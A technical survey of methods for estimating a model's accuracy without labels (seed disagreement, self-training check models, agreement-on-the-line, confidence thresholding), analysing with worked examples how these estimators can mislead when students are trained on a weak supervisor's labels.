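Kirsch and Gal's 2022 reply gives a shorter proof and a less favorable interpretation of the result. The expected disagreement rate is the error rate implied by the pooled votes. If 90% of the copies predict yes, and we treat that share as the probability that yes is correct, a random copy is wrong 18% of the time. The same theorem applies to any classifier that outputs probabilities, including a single network. Disagreement between seeds is therefore a form of confidence, and assuming calibration means assuming that this confidence is justified.

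They tested this assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The test images came from CIFAR-10 and from CINIC-10, which adds pictures of the same classes from another source. As the researchers included images on which the networks disagreed more, calibration got worse on both test sets, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Error still rose almost in step with disagreement, even though the calibration meant to explain that relationship had worsened.

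Kirsch and Gal also objected that checking calibration requires labels. Jiang and colleagues added this as a caveat in the published version of their paper. They suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when the test data comes from the same source as the training data.

Their own results on other kinds of data show that the assumption can fail badly. They fine-tuned networks, pretrained on a large photo collection, on pictures in one style and tested them on the same seven classes in another style.

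| Training pictures | Test pictures | Disagreement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | Art | 25.3% | 25.6% |
| Photos | Sketches | 25.0% | 71.8% |

Without labels, these two cases look nearly identical. In the second case, pairs of networks agreed on 75% of the sketches but were right on only 28%, so they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 47%. What they had learned from photos led them to make the same mistakes on sketches.

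Fine-tuned language models can also share most of their errors, even on familiar data with trusted labels. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of several standard tasks. They report accuracy and the agreement between seeds, which we can put into the formula above to get the share of errors that two runs have in common.

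| Task | Error | Disagreement | Errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 5.5% | 3.2% | 71% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 15.0% | 5.2% | 83% |
| Is this answer about the passage correct? (MultiRC) | 21.0% | 23.8% | 43% |
| Which cause or effect is more plausible? (COPA) | 26.8% | 32.4% | 40% |
| Does the word mean the same in both sentences? (WiC) | 31.6% | 20.9% | 67% |

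On BoolQ, the estimate would be 95% when the true accuracy is 85%. WiC has the highest error rate of the five tasks but less disagreement than MultiRC or COPA. Accuracy on MultiRC and COPA had a standard deviation of about 12 points across seeds, so some of the disagreement there probably comes from runs that went badly. The estimator may do better at comparing configurations on one task, which is what a team would normally do, than at comparing tasks. How much the copies differ also depends on which parts of fine-tuning are random.

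### Students trained on the same weak labels

The proof uses the right answers only in the definition of calibration, and it doesn't require them to be true. We can therefore replace them with the supervisor's labels. If we assume that the supervisor says yes on a share q of the questions where a share q of the students says yes, the same proof shows that the students' disagreement rate equals the rate at which a student disagrees with the supervisor.

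Training on weak labels pushes students towards this second kind of calibration, since they learn to predict the supervisor's labels. In the image experiments, the training labels and the true labels were the same, so the results can't show which the votes were calibrated to.

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 30 of 100 questions. A student disagrees with it on 12, correcting 9 of its mistakes and adding 3 new ones, so the student is wrong on 24. If the students' votes are calibrated to the supervisor, two students disagree with each other on 12 questions on average. The accuracy estimated from this disagreement is 88%, but the true accuracy is 76%.

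The estimator is also redundant in this situation, because a team can have the supervisor label some fresh questions and count how often the student's answers differ from the supervisor's. Those labels would also let the team check the calibration condition, which meets Kirsch and Gal's objection, but this would only test calibration to the supervisor, not to the truth.

A looser bound holds without any calibration. If two students each disagree with the supervisor on 12% of questions, they can disagree with each other on at most 24%, because they agree wherever both follow the supervisor. The estimated accuracy is then at least 76%, however bad the supervisor's labels are. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that students with plain weak-to-strong training agreed with their supervisor on 87% to 90% of inputs. For two such students, the estimated accuracy would be at least 74% to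 80%, or 87% to 90% if their votes were calibrated to the supervisor.

Training the students on separate data doesn't solve the problem here, although it brought disagreement closer to error in the image experiments. If a team split the weakly labelled examples in half and trained one student on each half, both halves would still contain the same supervisor's misconceptions.

The estimator fails when the supervisor's mistakes are regular enough for the student to learn, but random mistakes tend to average out. If a supervisor labels by the correct rule but slips at random on 20% of inputs, copies of a student can agree with one another and with the truth while differing from the supervisor's labels 20% of the time. Their votes are then not calibrated to the supervisor, and their low disagreement rate correctly indicates a low error rate.

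All this is deduced from the proof, and no published experiment appears to test it. The tests of the disagreement estimator described above all use labels that the researchers treated as correct.

An Intel study, *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026), comes close to testing this deduction. Khan and Misri fine-tuned a small model to choose between named options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. A language model wrote the messages and labels for both the training and test sets. With the full training set, the fine-tuned models' answers differed from the test labels on 13.1% of items, and models trained with different seeds disagreed with each other on 9.5%. Because the same language model labelled both sets, the 13.1% strictly measures how often the fine-tuned models departed from the labeller. The ratio of the two rates,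 about 1.4, is close to the range that Jiang and colleagues found. This fits the deduction, but it can't separate departure from error, because most of the labels were probably right. An independent model disagreed with only 3.5% of them.

Khan and Misri also corrupted some of the training labels and left the test labels alone. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while replacing 20% with the option most easily confused with the original lowered it by 7.4 points. This suggests that students learn consistent mistakes more readily than random ones. If so, students trained with different seeds should share more of the added errors when the mistakes are consistent. Khan and Misri could not check this because they trained only one model for each kind of corruption, but training a second would take little compute. The experiments in the appendices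 of Burns and colleagues could provide another test, since, according to *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they compare random with correlated supervisor errors at the same supervisor accuracy.

A team could also vary the supervisor along with the student. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) analyses a simplified model of fine-tuning in which part of the supervisor's error is variance, the part that depends on which examples were in its training data. Where student and supervisor rely on the same features, the student reproduces this variance, and more weak labels do not reduce it. Students of one supervisor all inherit the same errors from this source, so their disagreement does not reveal them. If the team instead retrained the supervisor on a new sample for each student, these errors would differ between students and show up as disagreement. Mistakes common to every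 version of the supervisor would remain hidden. With human supervisors, the equivalent would be to use different people for each student, though misconceptions that those people share would also remain hidden.

### How the estimator can choose the worse student

Weak labels can also make the ranking of configurations wrong. Suppose a team trains on yes-or-no questions, with two configurations and two copies of a student for each.

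| | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that both copies make | 28% | 13% |
| Further errors of each copy | 2% | 7% |
| True error rate | 30% | 20% |
| Disagreement between copies | 4% | 14% |
| Estimated accuracy | 96% | 86% |
| True accuracy | 70% | 80% |

The team sees only the disagreement and estimated accuracy. It picks A, with a selection regret of 10 points.

Configuration A might train for a long time, so that both copies end up close to the supervisor's labels and repeat its mistakes. Configuration B might stop early, so that its copies disagree more but repeat fewer of those mistakes. In the formula e = d/2 + s, the disagreement d covers only the errors that the copies don't share. Across the settings that Jiang and colleagues tried, the shared and unshared errors must have risen and fallen roughly together, or disagreement could not have ranked the settings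 so well. Imitation can make them move in opposite directions, because as the student fits the weak labels more closely, its copies become more alike and s grows while d shrinks. A team that chose its stopping point by the lowest disagreement would then tend to stop too late.

Choosing the configuration with the highest disagreement is no better, since copies of a poorly trained student also disagree a lot. Disagreement does give a lower limit on the error, however. Whenever two copies give different answers, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least d/2. That is at least 7% for configuration B and at least 2% for A. This limit doesn't depend on where the training labels came from.

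### Training other models to find the errors

If copies share too many errors, one remedy is to train models that disagree with the student specifically where it is wrong. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, developed a method of this kind. It takes a finished model, the labelled data used to train it and a set of unlabelled test inputs, and works as follows:

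1. Train several "check models" on the labelled data.
2. Let the check models vote on each test input. Where the majority differs from the finished model's answer, mark that answer as a suspected error and give the input the majority's answer as a provisional label.
3. Train the check models again on the original labels together with the provisional ones, which get a tenth of the weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times. The estimated accuracy is the share of inputs that remain unmarked.

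The reason for repeating is an identity that follows from the same algebra as before. For two possible answers,

accuracy − agreement = e_c − 2e_mc

where agreement is the average rate at which check models agree with the finished model, e_c is their average error rate, and e_mc is the average share of inputs on which a check model and the finished model are both wrong. Agreement equals accuracy when half of the check models' errors are shared with the finished model. They don't have to be accurate or calibrated for this, but if they share more than half, agreement overstates accuracy. Both learn from the same data, so this is the usual problem. Training on the provisional labels is meant to reduce the shared errors.

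An earlier method, which Chen and colleagues call proxy risk, trains one check model to disagree with the finished model as much as possible on all the test inputs. This tends to make the accuracy estimate too low. Chen and colleagues instead encourage disagreement only on answers already suspected to be wrong.

They prove that their estimate is close to the true accuracy if the check models meet three conditions. The check models must be mostly right where the finished model is right, and they must mostly disagree with it on inputs already marked. On the finished model's remaining errors, the check models must either give the right answer or disagree among themselves.

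In the experiments, repeated training made the estimates more accurate on average. One finished model, trained on plain handwritten digits, was right on only 27.2% of digits with coloured backgrounds. The estimate of its accuracy was 33.1% from the first vote and 27.5% from the retrained check models. Over six such pairs of datasets, the mean absolute error of the estimates fell from 4.0 to 1.7 percentage points, though the estimate got slightly worse on two pairs.

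Different random seeds alone were often not enough for accurate estimates. Two versions of the method were tested on 59 tasks in five groups, with standard networks as the finished models. The first used check models that differed only in their initial weights, and its mean absolute error ranged from 1.5 points for wildlife photos to 16.4 points for digits. The second also trained the check models to represent training and test inputs in similar ways, which made them more accurate on the test inputs. Its mean error was between 1.8 and 3.5 points in every group. On the coloured digits, these check models were about 94% accurate.

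All these tasks used the datasets' own training labels, taken as correct, and the difficulty came from unfamiliar test inputs. With weak labels, the third condition is likely to fail. If the supervisor's mistakes are learnable, check models trained on its labels will all make the same mistakes. The guarantee of Chen and colleagues then doesn't apply, because it requires some diversity among the check models on the errors they miss.

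Self-training can then make matters worse. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 30 of 100 questions, and the student corrects 10 of these mistakes, copies the other 20 and makes no new ones. Its accuracy is 80%. The check models, trained on the same weak labels, repeat 26 of the supervisor's mistakes, including the 20 that the student copied. Their vote differs from the student's answer on the other 6, so the first estimate is 94%. The student's 6 marked answers are all correct, but the provisional labels for those questions are the supervisor's mistakes.

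The next round trains the check models on those mistakes. If they repeat all 30, they will mark all 10 of the student's corrections. The estimate falls to 90%, the student's rate of agreement with the supervisor. This is closer to the true accuracy of 80%, but only because the method now counts every correction as an error, while the 20 real errors stay unmarked. A more accurate student would get a lower estimate. For example, a student that had corrected 20 of the mistakes would be 90% accurate, but check models that repeated all 30 would estimate its accuracy at 80%.

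The method is more likely to work if the check models learn from labels that the supervisor didn't write. For example, a team might have trusted labels for easier questions and use the method to check the student's answers to harder ones, which resembles the original setting. The check models would not have to be better than the student. On three of the wildlife datasets, they were 4 to 10 points less accurate than the model they were checking, but the estimates were within 4 points of its true accuracy because the check models disagreed among themselves on many of its errors. The method could still fail if the check models shared the student's mistakes for another reason, such as a common base model.

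## Predicting accuracy on new data from agreement-on-the-line

A team that has trusted labels for easier questions can measure the gap between its models' agreement and their accuracy on those questions. If this gap changes in a regular way from easier to harder questions, the team can estimate accuracy on the harder ones from agreement alone. *Agreement-on-the-Line*, by Baek and colleagues, reports this kind of pattern in hundreds of neural networks. Students trained by the same supervisor may not follow it, because they can share far more mistakes on hard questions than on easy ones.

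### Two lines with nearly the same slope

In 2021 John Miller and colleagues compared classifiers' accuracy on familiar data, which comes from the same source as their training data, with their accuracy on new data from a different source. When plotted against each other, the two accuracies fell close to a straight line across many classifiers. They called this pattern accuracy-on-the-line.

The line is straightest on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2, so a gain of one point counts for more near 100% than in the middle. If Φ⁻¹ stands for the conversion, the line is

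Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Suppose the slope a is 0.9 and the intercept b is −0.3. A model that is 90% accurate on familiar data has a probit value of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.3 gives 0.85, which converts back to an accuracy of 80% on the new data.

Fitting this line directly takes trusted labels for the new data. Baek and colleagues therefore plotted how often pairs of models agreed on each of the two datasets. Where the accuracies followed a straight line, the agreement rates did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so a team can fit the agreement line and use it in place of the accuracy line.

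The estimate from disagreement between seeds works only if agreement equals accuracy, whereas this method allows them to differ. If the lines coincide, the gap between a pair's average accuracy and its agreement on new data is the slope a times the same gap on familiar data, measured on the probit scale. Models can share most of their errors without making the estimate less accurate, as long as they do so to a corresponding degree on both datasets.

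Baek and colleagues call the match between the agreement and accuracy lines unintuitive and leave explaining it to future work. In their experiments, the match was specific to neural networks. Agreement between other classifiers, such as random forests, sometimes also followed a straight line, but usually with a different slope from accuracy.

### The two algorithms

The simpler algorithm, ALine-S, works as follows:

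1. Measure each model's accuracy on familiar data with trusted labels.
2. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the familiar data and on the new data.
3. Convert the agreement rates to the probit scale and fit a straight line, which gives a and b.
4. Put each model's familiar accuracy through that line to estimate its accuracy on the new data.

ALine-S uses agreement on the new data only to fit the line. ALine-D also uses each model's own agreement rates. For every pair of models, it sets up the equation

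average new accuracy = new agreement + a × (average familiar accuracy − familiar agreement)

with every term on the probit scale. Each pair gives one equation and each model adds one unknown, so three models are enough for a solution. With more models, the algorithm finds the accuracies that fit all the equations best.

For example, suppose two models are each 90% accurate on familiar data and agree on 92% of it. With the slope and intercept above, we would expect them to agree on 83% of the new data and be 80% accurate on it. If they actually agree on 85%, the extra agreement raises the equation's estimate of their average accuracy to 82%.

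The algorithms also differ in how they rank students. If the slope is positive, ALine-S always ranks them by their accuracy on familiar data, so it adds nothing to a ranking the team already has. That ranking is often reasonable. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) notes that language models that perform better on familiar data are also likely to do better on new data, and it removes this effect statistically before comparing different test sets. ALine-D can change the order, but it favours models that agree with the others more than expected, and a student might do that because it imitates the supervisor more closely.

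### How well the lines match

Baek and colleagues studied more than 20 shifts, or changes from familiar to new data. They used 467 networks for the CIFAR-10 image collection, about 50 for the larger ImageNet collection and 157 to 269 for each of the three real-world shifts below. An R² of 1 means the points lie exactly on a straight line. The last column gives the mean absolute error of ALine-D in percentage points.

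| New data | Accuracy slope | Agreement slope | Accuracy R² | Agreement R² | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new images for CIFAR-10) | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another new set) | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.9 |
| ImageNetV2 (new images for ImageNet) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.5 |
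| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 1.3 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 |
| Tissue from other hospitals (Camelyon17) | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 |

ALine-D's error was below half a point on two more shifts with straight lines, so it was within about 2 points of the true accuracy on seven of the eight shifts where the line held. Using the agreement rate itself as the estimate gave errors of 2.6 to 9.0 points on the same eight shifts.

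The method failed on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, but there were signs of the problem in the unlabelled data. On Camelyon17, networks with the same accuracy on familiar data differed widely in accuracy on tissue from other hospitals, so their accuracies did not fall on a line. The agreement rates were scattered too, which a team can see without labels. This is an advantage over methods that give an accuracy estimate with no sign of whether to trust it.

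The warning detects when the agreement points don't form a line, but not when they form a different line from the accuracy points. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line was almost perfectly straight, but its slope differed from the accuracy slope by more than chance would explain, and the error was nearly 4 points.

In tests on three shifts, fewer than 15 models were usually enough to estimate accuracy, so a team doesn't need hundreds. Checkpoints saved during a single training run also worked, with errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. Such estimates could help a team decide when to stop training a student. But those networks were trained on correct labels, so the result doesn't show whether the estimates would detect the decline in accuracy that weak labels can cause late in training.

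### Students fine-tuned from one base model

Most of these networks were trained from scratch for a long time, which gave them many chances to become different from one another. Students in weak-to-strong training usually start from one pretrained model and train briefly. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena et al., 2024) tested whether the method still works in that case.

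In one study, researchers fine-tuned the same base model many times, varying one source of randomness at a time. In one group of runs, they gave each model a different random output head, the final layer that turns the model's internal representation into an answer. In another, they changed the order of the training examples, and in a third, they trained each model on its own random tenth of the data. They also varied the length of training within each group, because models with the same accuracy on familiar data would not spread out along a line.

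For the image task, they trained only the output head on top of the CLIP model. For the text tasks, they updated all the weights of two small language models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M. One text task was to answer questions about a passage, and the models were trained on Wikipedia passages and tested on Amazon reviews or Reddit posts. The other was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score, so an error of 14.6% on a true accuracy of 70% is about 10 percentage points.

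| What differs between runs | Corrupted images (CIFAR10C) | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output head | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of examples | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of examples | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Models that differed only in the order or subset of their training data were too alike. They agreed almost as often on new data as on familiar data, even though their accuracy had fallen, so the agreement line overestimated their accuracy. In the image experiments of Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, separate training data brought agreement closer to accuracy than different initial weights did.

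For CLIP, all three groups of models produced straight agreement lines, so a team that had only reshuffled its training data would get a bad estimate without any warning. The accuracy line was the same for all three groups, but the agreement line depended on how the researchers had made the models differ. The unlabelled data does not show how much the models should differ.

Saxena and colleagues offer no theory of why the head matters so much. One possible reason is that brief training corrects a random head only where the familiar examples require it. The rest of its random initialization could then affect the answers to unfamiliar inputs.

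A new head is not always necessary or available. Language models often write out their answers using their existing output layer. When GPT-2 was fine-tuned this way, with some small added weights randomized instead, all three sources of variation worked about equally well. On one classification task where only the output head of GPT2-Medium was trained, data subsets did slightly better than random heads, with an error of 5.3% against 5.9%. A team would have to test which kind of variation suits its own models, which requires trusted labels.

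Another option is to mix base models. Fine-tuned versions of 11 language models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families all fell on one accuracy line, and the agreement line matched it. ALine-D's errors ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% on six text shifts. Students built from different base models would be less likely to share mistakes from pretraining, but they would still learn from the same supervisor.

These experiments also show how straight the agreement line has to be. Saxena and colleagues set aside shifts with an agreement R² of 0.95 or less. On ten kinds of image corruption with R² between 0.85 and 0.93, ALine-D was off by 35% to 74%. Camelyon17 had an R² of 0.59 but an error of only 10%, so R² does not predict the size of the error. Some shifts that passed the cut-off still had errors of up to 18%.

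### When models learn the same shortcut

Weak labels can teach all students the same wrong rule. The nearest equivalent in research on shifted data is a spurious correlation, a cue that predicts the label in training but doesn't make it correct. If most cats in the training photos are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, a classifier can do well on those photos by using the background.

In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several image datasets. In some datasets, a shortcut for predicting the label worked for most of the training images. Their test sets contained equal numbers of images where the shortcut worked and where it failed. On these datasets, accuracy followed a curve instead of a line, and agreement followed another curve above it, so agreement-based estimates were systematically too high. In datasets with a rare group but no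 shortcut, agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly.

Their explanation is that models using the same shortcut make the same errors, as students of one supervisor can.

Wrong training labels can reverse the line as well as shift it. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a shortcut to the label, and added random label errors with a probability of 50%. Among models that trained until they fitted every label, those with higher familiar accuracy did worse on the new data, so choosing the best model on familiar data would mean choosing one of the worst on new data. The relation was positive without label errors, and positive but weaker among models that had not fitted all the wrong labels, for instance because they had stopped training early.

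This is another reason to stop training a student before it fits its weak labels closely. But these label errors were random, and students can learn a supervisor's systematic mistakes without memorizing individual examples, so stopping early may protect less against those mistakes.

A straight line for a whole dataset can also hide the opposite trend in part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), chest X-ray classifiers' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on new data had a correlation of 0.86. But on 55,000 of the roughly 71,000 new X-rays, the correlation was −0.60. The researchers found this subset by searching for images that would break the line, and randomly chosen subsets kept the positive trend. However, the reversed trend also appeared in models they hadn't used in the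 search, so it wasn't just an accident of the selection. A student with a better overall estimate could therefore be worse on a large and important group of questions.

The method's good record may also be due partly to the choice of test data. After auditing leading benchmarks, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most lack the kind of shift that makes shortcuts harmful. When a shift meets the conditions they derive, accuracy-on-the-line disappears.

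### Weak labels in place of trusted ones

The algorithms need trusted labels for the familiar data. If a team uses the supervisor's labels instead, the agreement line stays the same, because fitting it takes no labels. But the estimate then starts from the student's agreement with the supervisor rather than its accuracy.

A student that agrees with its supervisor on 90% of the familiar questions gets an estimated accuracy of 80% on the new ones, using the slope of 0.9 and intercept of −0.3 from the first example. If the student is right on only 80% of the familiar questions, the same line gives 68%, so the estimate is 12 points too high even though the line is correct.

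If the supervisor is a neural network and its agreement with the students follows the same line as the students' agreement with one another, the 80% is a good prediction of how often the student will agree with the supervisor on the new questions. But the team could measure this agreement directly, just as it could measure disagreement between seeds.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Trusted labels for easy questions would give the estimate a correct starting point, but the line would then have to hold from easy questions to hard ones. It might, because the shifts on which researchers found the line are partly shifts from easy to hard. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) found that shifted image datasets contain more images that networks tend to confuse, and that this is a major source of the drop in accuracy.

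These shifts are milder than the one a team would face, however, because the new datasets still contain many easy images. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked only at the images that models most often got wrong, accuracy on familiar data had almost no relation to accuracy on those images. The same might be true of a set of only hard questions. If every student scores close to 100% on the easy questions, the slope would also be uncertain because the points would bunch together.

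The supervisor's mistakes make the shift from easy to hard questions even harder to handle. The supervisor is mostly right on easy questions, so its students have few of its mistakes to share there. It is wrong more often on hard questions, and the students may all learn the same mistakes. If they do, the gap between agreement and accuracy grows in a way that can't be seen from the easy questions.

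Suppose two students answer yes-or-no questions with these results:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each student | 94% | 75% |
| Agreement between them | 95% | 88% |
| Share of each student's errors that both make | 58% | 76% |

The team knows everything in the first two rows except the 75%. For any slope between 0.5 and 1, the ALine-D equation estimates the students' accuracy on the hard questions at 86% or 87%, more than 10 points above their true accuracy. The equation makes a small correction to the 88% because agreement on the easy questions was only one point higher than accuracy.

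With more students trained by the same supervisor, the agreement rates could still form a straight line, as they did for the reshuffled CLIP models, and the built-in check would not detect a problem.

A better check would use questions of intermediate difficulty that people can still answer reliably. The team could fit both lines from the easy questions to the intermediate ones and see whether they coincide. If the lines differ, the team should not trust the estimate for the hard questions. Matching lines would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the supervisor will probably make more mistakes on the hardest questions, and its students may share more of those mistakes.

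## Estimating accuracy from the student's confidence

The estimators so far compare the answers of several models. Another signal is a single student's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any possible answer. If a student's confidence matched how often it was right, a team could estimate its accuracy by averaging its confidence over all the questions. But a student trained on weak labels learns to predict what the supervisor would answer, so its confidence may reflect how likely the supervisor is to give an answer rather than how likely that answer is to be correct.

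### Three ways to turn confidence into accuracy

The simplest estimate is average confidence, the mean of the student's confidence over the unlabelled questions. It is correct if the student is calibrated, or if its overconfidence on some questions cancels its underconfidence on others.

Difference of confidences uses trusted labels for familiar data to correct for a student that is generally too sure of itself:

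estimated accuracy = familiar accuracy + (average confidence on new data − average confidence on familiar data)

This works if the student is overconfident by the same amount on both datasets.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, counts answers instead of averaging probabilities. It first finds a threshold t on the familiar data and then applies it to the new data:

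share of familiar answers with confidence below t = error rate on familiar data

estimated error rate on new data = share of new answers with confidence below t

Suppose a student answers ten familiar questions and gets seven right, then answers ten new ones.

| | Confidence in each answer (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions | 99, 97, 95, 92, 90, 85, 80, 70, 65, 55 | 82.8% |
| New questions | 96, 93, 88, 81, 78, 72, 66, 62, 58, 52 | 74.6% |

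Three familiar answers are wrong, so three confidences must fall below the threshold. Any threshold between 70% and 80% works, such as 75%. Five of the ten new answers have a confidence below 75%, so ATC estimates the accuracy on new data at 50%. Average confidence gives an estimate of 75%, and difference of confidences gives 62%.

ATC's estimate is exactly right when the number of wrong answers above the threshold equals the number of right answers below it, even if neither number is zero. The threshold makes these numbers equal on the familiar data, and the method assumes that they are also equal on the new data.

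Garg and colleagues also tried thresholding entropy, which measures how evenly the student spreads its probability over all the answers. With only two possible answers, entropy and confidence rank the questions in the same order and give the same estimate.

They tested the methods mainly on image classifiers, and calibrated each model on the familiar data before estimating its accuracy. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points. The ATC results use entropy, and "seed disagreement" is the method of Jiang and colleagues.

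| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Seed disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected images | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
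| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Garg and colleagues report that, overall, ATC is two to four times more accurate than earlier methods. Many of the rows fit that summary, but the improvement was smaller on corrupted ImageNet images and on reviews. The worst failures came when familiar classes contained subtypes that were missing from training. ATC was still the best method there, but its error of 18 points is too large for most decisions. Some failures are inevitable, since no method can identify accuracy without an assumption about how the labels behave.

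### What weak labels do to confidence

Training on weak labels tends to calibrate a single student's confidence to the supervisor's labels, as it does with the pooled votes of several students. If the supervisor answers yes to 80% of a set of questions that the student can't tell apart, the student fits the weak labels best by giving yes a probability of 80% on each question, even if the right answer is always no.

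The effect is milder if the labels reflect the supervisor's uncertainty. Burns and colleagues trained their students on the supervisor's probabilities, which they found to be well calibrated in most cases. A student that reproduced such probabilities exactly would be as accurate as its supervisor, and its average confidence would be a good estimate of its accuracy. The estimate becomes unreliable when the student is more accurate than the supervisor, which is the goal of weak-to-strong training.

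In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) examine how calibration passes from supervisor to student. They measure calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right. According to one of their theorems, the student's calibration error must approach the supervisor's as the two models' probabilities become more alike.

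A simple case contradicts the theorem. Suppose yes is the right answer to half of the questions, and the supervisor always assigns a probability of 50% to each answer, so it is perfectly calibrated. The student always assigns 51% to the right answer. Their probabilities are almost identical, so the theorem would limit the student's calibration error to about 1.4 points. But the student is right every time, so its confidence is 49 points too low. Similar probabilities imply similar average confidence, so a student can become much more accurate without a visible change in this estimate.

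Yao and colleagues had small GPT-2 and Pythia language models judge which of two chatbot replies was more harmless. Larger students had larger calibration errors. With longer training, the students became less accurate but better calibrated, as their accuracy and calibration error both fell towards the supervisor's. The largest GPT-2 student ended up less accurate than its supervisor. A team that stopped training when calibration was best would therefore stop too late, after accuracy had already fallen.

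### A loss that rewards the student for trusting itself

Burns and colleagues deliberately changed how students treat their own confidence. Their auxiliary confidence loss has two terms:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, hardened answer)

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probabilities move away from the target. The hardened answer is the student's current prediction, rounded to yes or no. The cut-off for rounding is set for each batch so that half the examples get a yes, because the datasets were balanced. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rose from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

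The two terms are equivalent to training on a single mixed target:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × hardened answer

Suppose the supervisor gives yes a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%, which rounds to 100%. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100% = 82.5%. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 30%, but with this loss its answer can stay yes.

The confidence loss is meant to help the student learn the task from the supervisor without learning the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students trained with it copied fewer of those mistakes, in addition to the large rise in PGR described earlier. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, choosing the stopping point with trusted labels instead of weak ones improved PGR by 15 percentage points without the loss, but only about 5 points with it. This suggests that the students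 were fitting the supervisor's errors less. In a few of the most successful cases, students agreed with the truth more often than with their supervisor. The loss slightly reduced performance when the student was not much larger than the supervisor.

But the loss also raises confidence in wrong answers. With α at 0.75, the target for the hardened answer is never below 75%. Suppose the supervisor is 75% confident in every answer and the student agrees with it on 80% of questions. The student's target is then about 94% where they agree and 81% where they disagree, so a student that fits these targets has an average confidence of 91%. In the opening example, a student that agreed equally often with a 75% accurate supervisor could be anywhere from 55% to 95% accurate.

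*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) also concludes that students gain more from weak supervision when their probabilities are more concentrated. A student trained with a good method can therefore be highly confident and still be less accurate than its confidence suggests.

### Sharpening the probabilities

Average confidence can rise without any change in the student's answers. One way to raise it is to lower the temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities, and one above 1 flattens them. For a yes-or-no question, halving the temperature squares the odds, so a confidence of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 94% (16 to 1).

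| Confidence in five answers | | | | | | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharpening | 95% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 79% |
| After sharpening | 99.7% | 98.8% | 94.1% | 84.5% | 69.2% | 89% |

Sharpening raises average confidence by 10 points although every answer is the same. It doesn't change ATC's estimate if the team refits the threshold. If three of the five answers are right, the threshold must lie between 70% and 80% before sharpening and between 84.5% and 94.1% afterwards, and the same two answers fall below it in both cases. The estimate also stays the same under any other rescaling that keeps the confidences in the same order, including on new data. A team that kept its old threshold of 75% after sharpening would count four answers above it and estimate accuracy at 80% instead of 60%.

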